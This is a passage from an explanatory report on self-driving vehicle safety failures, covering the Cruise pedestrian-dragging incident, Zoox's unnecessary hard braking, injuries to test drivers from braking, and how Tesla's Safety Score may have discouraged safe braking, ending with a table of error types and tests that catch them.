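Exponent's own figures suggest that the car could have avoided its first impact with the woman if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her, although Exponent is more lenient and writes that this may not have been possible. Exponent calculates that the car would have avoided contact if it had ordered braking 0.78 seconds before hitting her, and the Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before. Steady braking of about 1.3 m/s² from that moment would have been enough. The car began braking a quarter of a second before contact. Its software had predicted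 paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for how such a collision could affect the car's own lane. A human driver, who needs two or three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, would probably have hit her too.

A test with a dummy lying low in front of the car could have revealed the later error. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025), Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said the fault could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. Engineers could also have simulated each type of collision, given the software the wrong impact location, and checked whether the car moved. The safest general rule is that a car that has hit a person stays still until its sensors, or someone who can see the scene, confirm that nobody is underneath or in the way. Cruise told NHTSA that its updated software would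 have kept the car stationary.

Crash statistics would not have revealed the danger in time. By Cruise's account, this was the first time its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. A record that ended at the first impact would also have left out the dragging. That night, Cruise staff drafted a statement telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her. An engineer worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had moved again and told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning.

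In meetings with regulators later that day, Cruise played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging aloud, and poor internet connections probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead the regulators, though it did not interview them. Cruise accepted the findings, and had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025.

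### Zoox: braking into a collision from behind

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had the opposite problem to Uber's. Its cars sometimes braked hard unnecessarily, and motorcyclists ran into the back of them. In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, into two such crashes. Both happened in daylight and left the rider with minor injuries.

Zoox described two incidents in a chronology that accompanied its recall. In Las Vegas on 24 April 2024, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, just as the Zoox car braked unnecessarily hard for a nearby cyclist. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox car and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, which helped cause the motorcyclist to hit the car.

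A motorcyclist doing 60 km/h, 8 metres behind a car doing 50 km/h, has 2.9 seconds to steer around it if neither changes speed. If the car suddenly brakes at 6 m/s², the rider has only 1.2 seconds. A rider who needs 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car before doing anything. In its letter to Zoox, quoted in IoT World Today's *Investigators Demand More Info on Amazon's Self-Driving Vehicles*, NHTSA also stressed the risk to people behind the car, who can't reasonably anticipate such braking.

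NHTSA asked Zoox for its mileage and hard-braking records as well as crash reports. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that Zoox's software had contributed to four collisions, up from two when the investigation began. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. One of the four did not have to be reported under the federal crash-reporting order, so anyone relying on those reports alone would have missed it.

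Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 because of two software faults, Reuters reported (Shepardson and Sophia, 2025). The software could brake too hard for a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk when the car's traffic light had just turned green, and it could wrongly predict a collision when a motorcycle or bicycle approached quickly from behind. Zoox had already corrected both faults by updating its test vehicles in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis that November. NHTSA closed its investigation at the end of March 2025, citing the recall and data from Zoox that showed the incidents had been resolved.

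Zoox's preliminary view was that neither fault was a defect or an unreasonable risk, because the situations were unlikely and the injuries minor. The likelihood argument is hard to accept, since the two crashes happened within four days in a fleet of a few hundred cars. However, Zoox put temporary measures in place the day after each crash and reported no repeat of either fault after 28 April. The severity argument is even weaker for motorcyclists, who can be seriously injured in a crash that would only dent a car.

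The error was a false alarm or an overreaction. A planner that weighs only what is ahead will assign needless braking no penalty beyond some discomfort. Engineers could have found the fault in simulation by adding a motorcycle close behind the car in scenes with cyclists nearby. On the road, they could record the gap and closing speed of the vehicle behind at every hard stop, which California's template for braking reports does not include. This would let them find dangerous false alarms before one causes a crash.

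### Test drivers injured without a crash

Sudden braking can also hurt the people inside the car. In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch published an analysis of records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. The records show at least 24 injuries to test drivers in 2024 and 2025. Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026) lists 16 injuries among Waymo's contractors and up to eight at Zoox.

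Most of the test drivers' injuries were sprains, back pain and whiplash from hard braking or sudden changes of direction. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that some of the injuries at Waymo happened at service depots. In one case, a Waymo car reversed unexpectedly and its steering wheel caught the test driver's hand, bending it until the driver heard a crack.

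Some of the braking seems to have been a mistake. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that a driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after a Waymo car braked for no known reason, and that at least two other incidents had no clear cause. Zoox drivers described cars braking for debris that did not exist, and "nogo" events in which an internal problem shut down the whole driving system and the car stopped abruptly. Such a stop resembles the manoeuvres meant to reach a minimal risk condition, and it can injure people even when no other vehicle is near.

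According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, a Waymo car braked so hard after detecting children in its path that its test driver missed 175 days of work. If the car would otherwise have hit a child, the braking was right and the driver's injury was the lesser harm. Yet the stop would count as a failure if safety were measured only by injuries to employees, and as a success if it were measured only by collisions.

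An investigator would need the distance to the children, the car's speed and its peak braking to decide which it was, and none of these appears in the press accounts. If the car needed to brake at 3 m/s² and used 8 m/s², gentler braking would have protected everyone. If it needed 8 m/s², the question, as in the Santa Monica collision, is whether it should have been going more slowly near children. The direction of the error is therefore unknown, and there may have been no error in the braking.

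Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators. Zoox said that it takes injuries to workers seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. Both are right that injury counts should be compared with miles driven. TechCrunch found that injuries had risen significantly, but so had test mileage, so the injury rate may not have changed.

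Even given the miles driven, injuries from movement alone could matter in an overall count of harm. If Waymo's operators drove 30 million miles in those two years, sixteen injuries would be one for every 1.9 million miles. That is similar to the rate for Waymo's driverless cars, which had one injury crash per 1.5 million miles by the company's own figures. The comparison is rough because workplace records and crash reports define injuries differently.

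Crash rates don't count these injuries when there is no collision. OSHA's records include test drivers because they are employees, but SlashGear points out that Zoox's reports to OSHA don't cover passengers. A company could find such injuries sooner by asking everyone on board about pain after a hard stop, then matching their answers with the car's braking log and a record of what it was braking for. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, more than a year after the recall. The recall concerned two situations, so its success does not show that Zoox had solved the broader problem.

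### Tesla's Safety Score and the yellow light

Tesla's Safety Score applies a similar measure to human drivers rather than to software that controls a car, as in the other cases. Drivers can see their score and change how they drive. Tesla introduced the score in September 2021 to help decide which owners could try a test version of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, and has also used it to set insurance premiums.

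The original score had five components: forward-collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and Autopilot shutting off because the driver ignored warnings. Tesla measured hard braking as the time spent braking above 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²) divided by the time spent braking above 0.1 g. It measured aggressive turning as the time spent turning above 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²) divided by the time spent turning above 0.2 g.

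If B and T are these two shares in per cent, and the other components are zero, the original formula comes to roughly:

`score = 115.4 - 15.4 * 1.127^B * 1.020^T`

A driver with no hard braking or aggressive turning scores 100. One percentage point of hard braking lowers the score by about 2 points, compared with 0.3 for aggressive turning. Tesla has since changed the formula several times.

Soon after the launch, some owners wrote on social media that they had driven through yellow or red lights to avoid a penalty for hard braking. This is plausible because American engineers commonly time yellow lights by assuming that drivers react within one second and brake at 10 feet per second squared (3.05 m/s²). That rate is just above Tesla's threshold, so a driver who brakes as the engineers assumed could be recorded as braking hard.

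Suppose a driver is travelling at 50 km/h and is 46 metres from the stop line when the light turns yellow. The yellow lasts about 3.3 seconds, so at that speed the car would reach the line just after the light turns red. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, stopping at the line requires braking at about 3.8 m/s² for 3.6 seconds, which is firm but safe on a dry road. If the driver also spent 100 seconds that day braking gently, between 0.1 g and 0.3 g, the hard-braking share is 3.5% and the day's score falls from 100 to about 92. Running the light would not have affected the score, because none of the five components recorded traffic lights.

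Using a ratio creates another loophole. If the same driver brakes gently for another 100 seconds that day, the share falls to 1.8% and the score rises to about 96, even though the hard stop still happened and the driver is no safer.

The evidence that Tesla's score made people run lights is thin. It consists of some owners' posts about their own driving, which news sites repeated. The posts show that drivers noticed the incentive, but not how many acted on it or whether anyone crashed as a result. Other owners may have left larger gaps and slowed down earlier, as Tesla wanted.

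Tesla's own evidence suggests instead that the score reduced collisions, but it is also weak. Zachary Kirkhorn, then its chief financial officer, told investors in October 2021 that customers using the score were 30% less likely to have a collision than those who weren't. These customers had chosen to take part, and many were trying to qualify for the new software, so they may have been more careful drivers to begin with. Even if the score reduced collisions on average, it could have encouraged some drivers to run lights.

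If the owners' accounts are accurate, Tesla's score penalised a safe action, braking for traffic lights, and ignored a dangerous alternative, crossing on red. Tesla could have tested for this error by having volunteers drive for a few weeks before showing them their scores, then comparing how often they crossed on red before and after. A second group that never saw its scores would have shown whether the rate had changed for some other reason. Tesla could also have excluded braking for traffic lights from the score, but drivers would then have lost a reason to slow down early for a light that was already red.

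### Types of error and how to catch them

Engineers need to run the checks in the table together, because fixing one error can cause another. Uber withheld braking to avoid responding to false alarms, and Zoox's cars later braked for false alarms and hurt motorcyclists behind them. Engineers who raise the threshold for emergency braking after a false alarm should therefore rerun the tests for missed hazards, and if they lower it, they should rerun the tests with vehicles close behind.

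| Type of error | Case | What the measure left out | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld response | Uber, Tempe | Real hazards that needed more than the permitted braking | Simulate increasingly urgent hazards and compare the braking applied with the braking needed; review every suppressed action |
| Dangerous route to a safe state | Cruise, San Francisco | Harm done while the car moved to its stopping place | Test every post-crash manoeuvre with a person under or beside the car and with wrong data about the impact |
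| False alarm or overreaction | Zoox | Risk to people behind the car | Simulate close followers, including motorcycles; record the gap and closing speed behind the car at every hard stop |
| Injury without a collision | Test drivers at Waymo's contractors and Zoox | People hurt by the car's movement alone | Collect injury reports from everyone on board, with mileage, and match them with braking logs and the reason for each stop |
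| Incentive to avoid a safe action | Tesla's Safety Score, if owners' accounts are accurate | Dangerous alternatives that cost no points | Measure the alternative, such as running red lights, before and after people see the score, with a comparison group |
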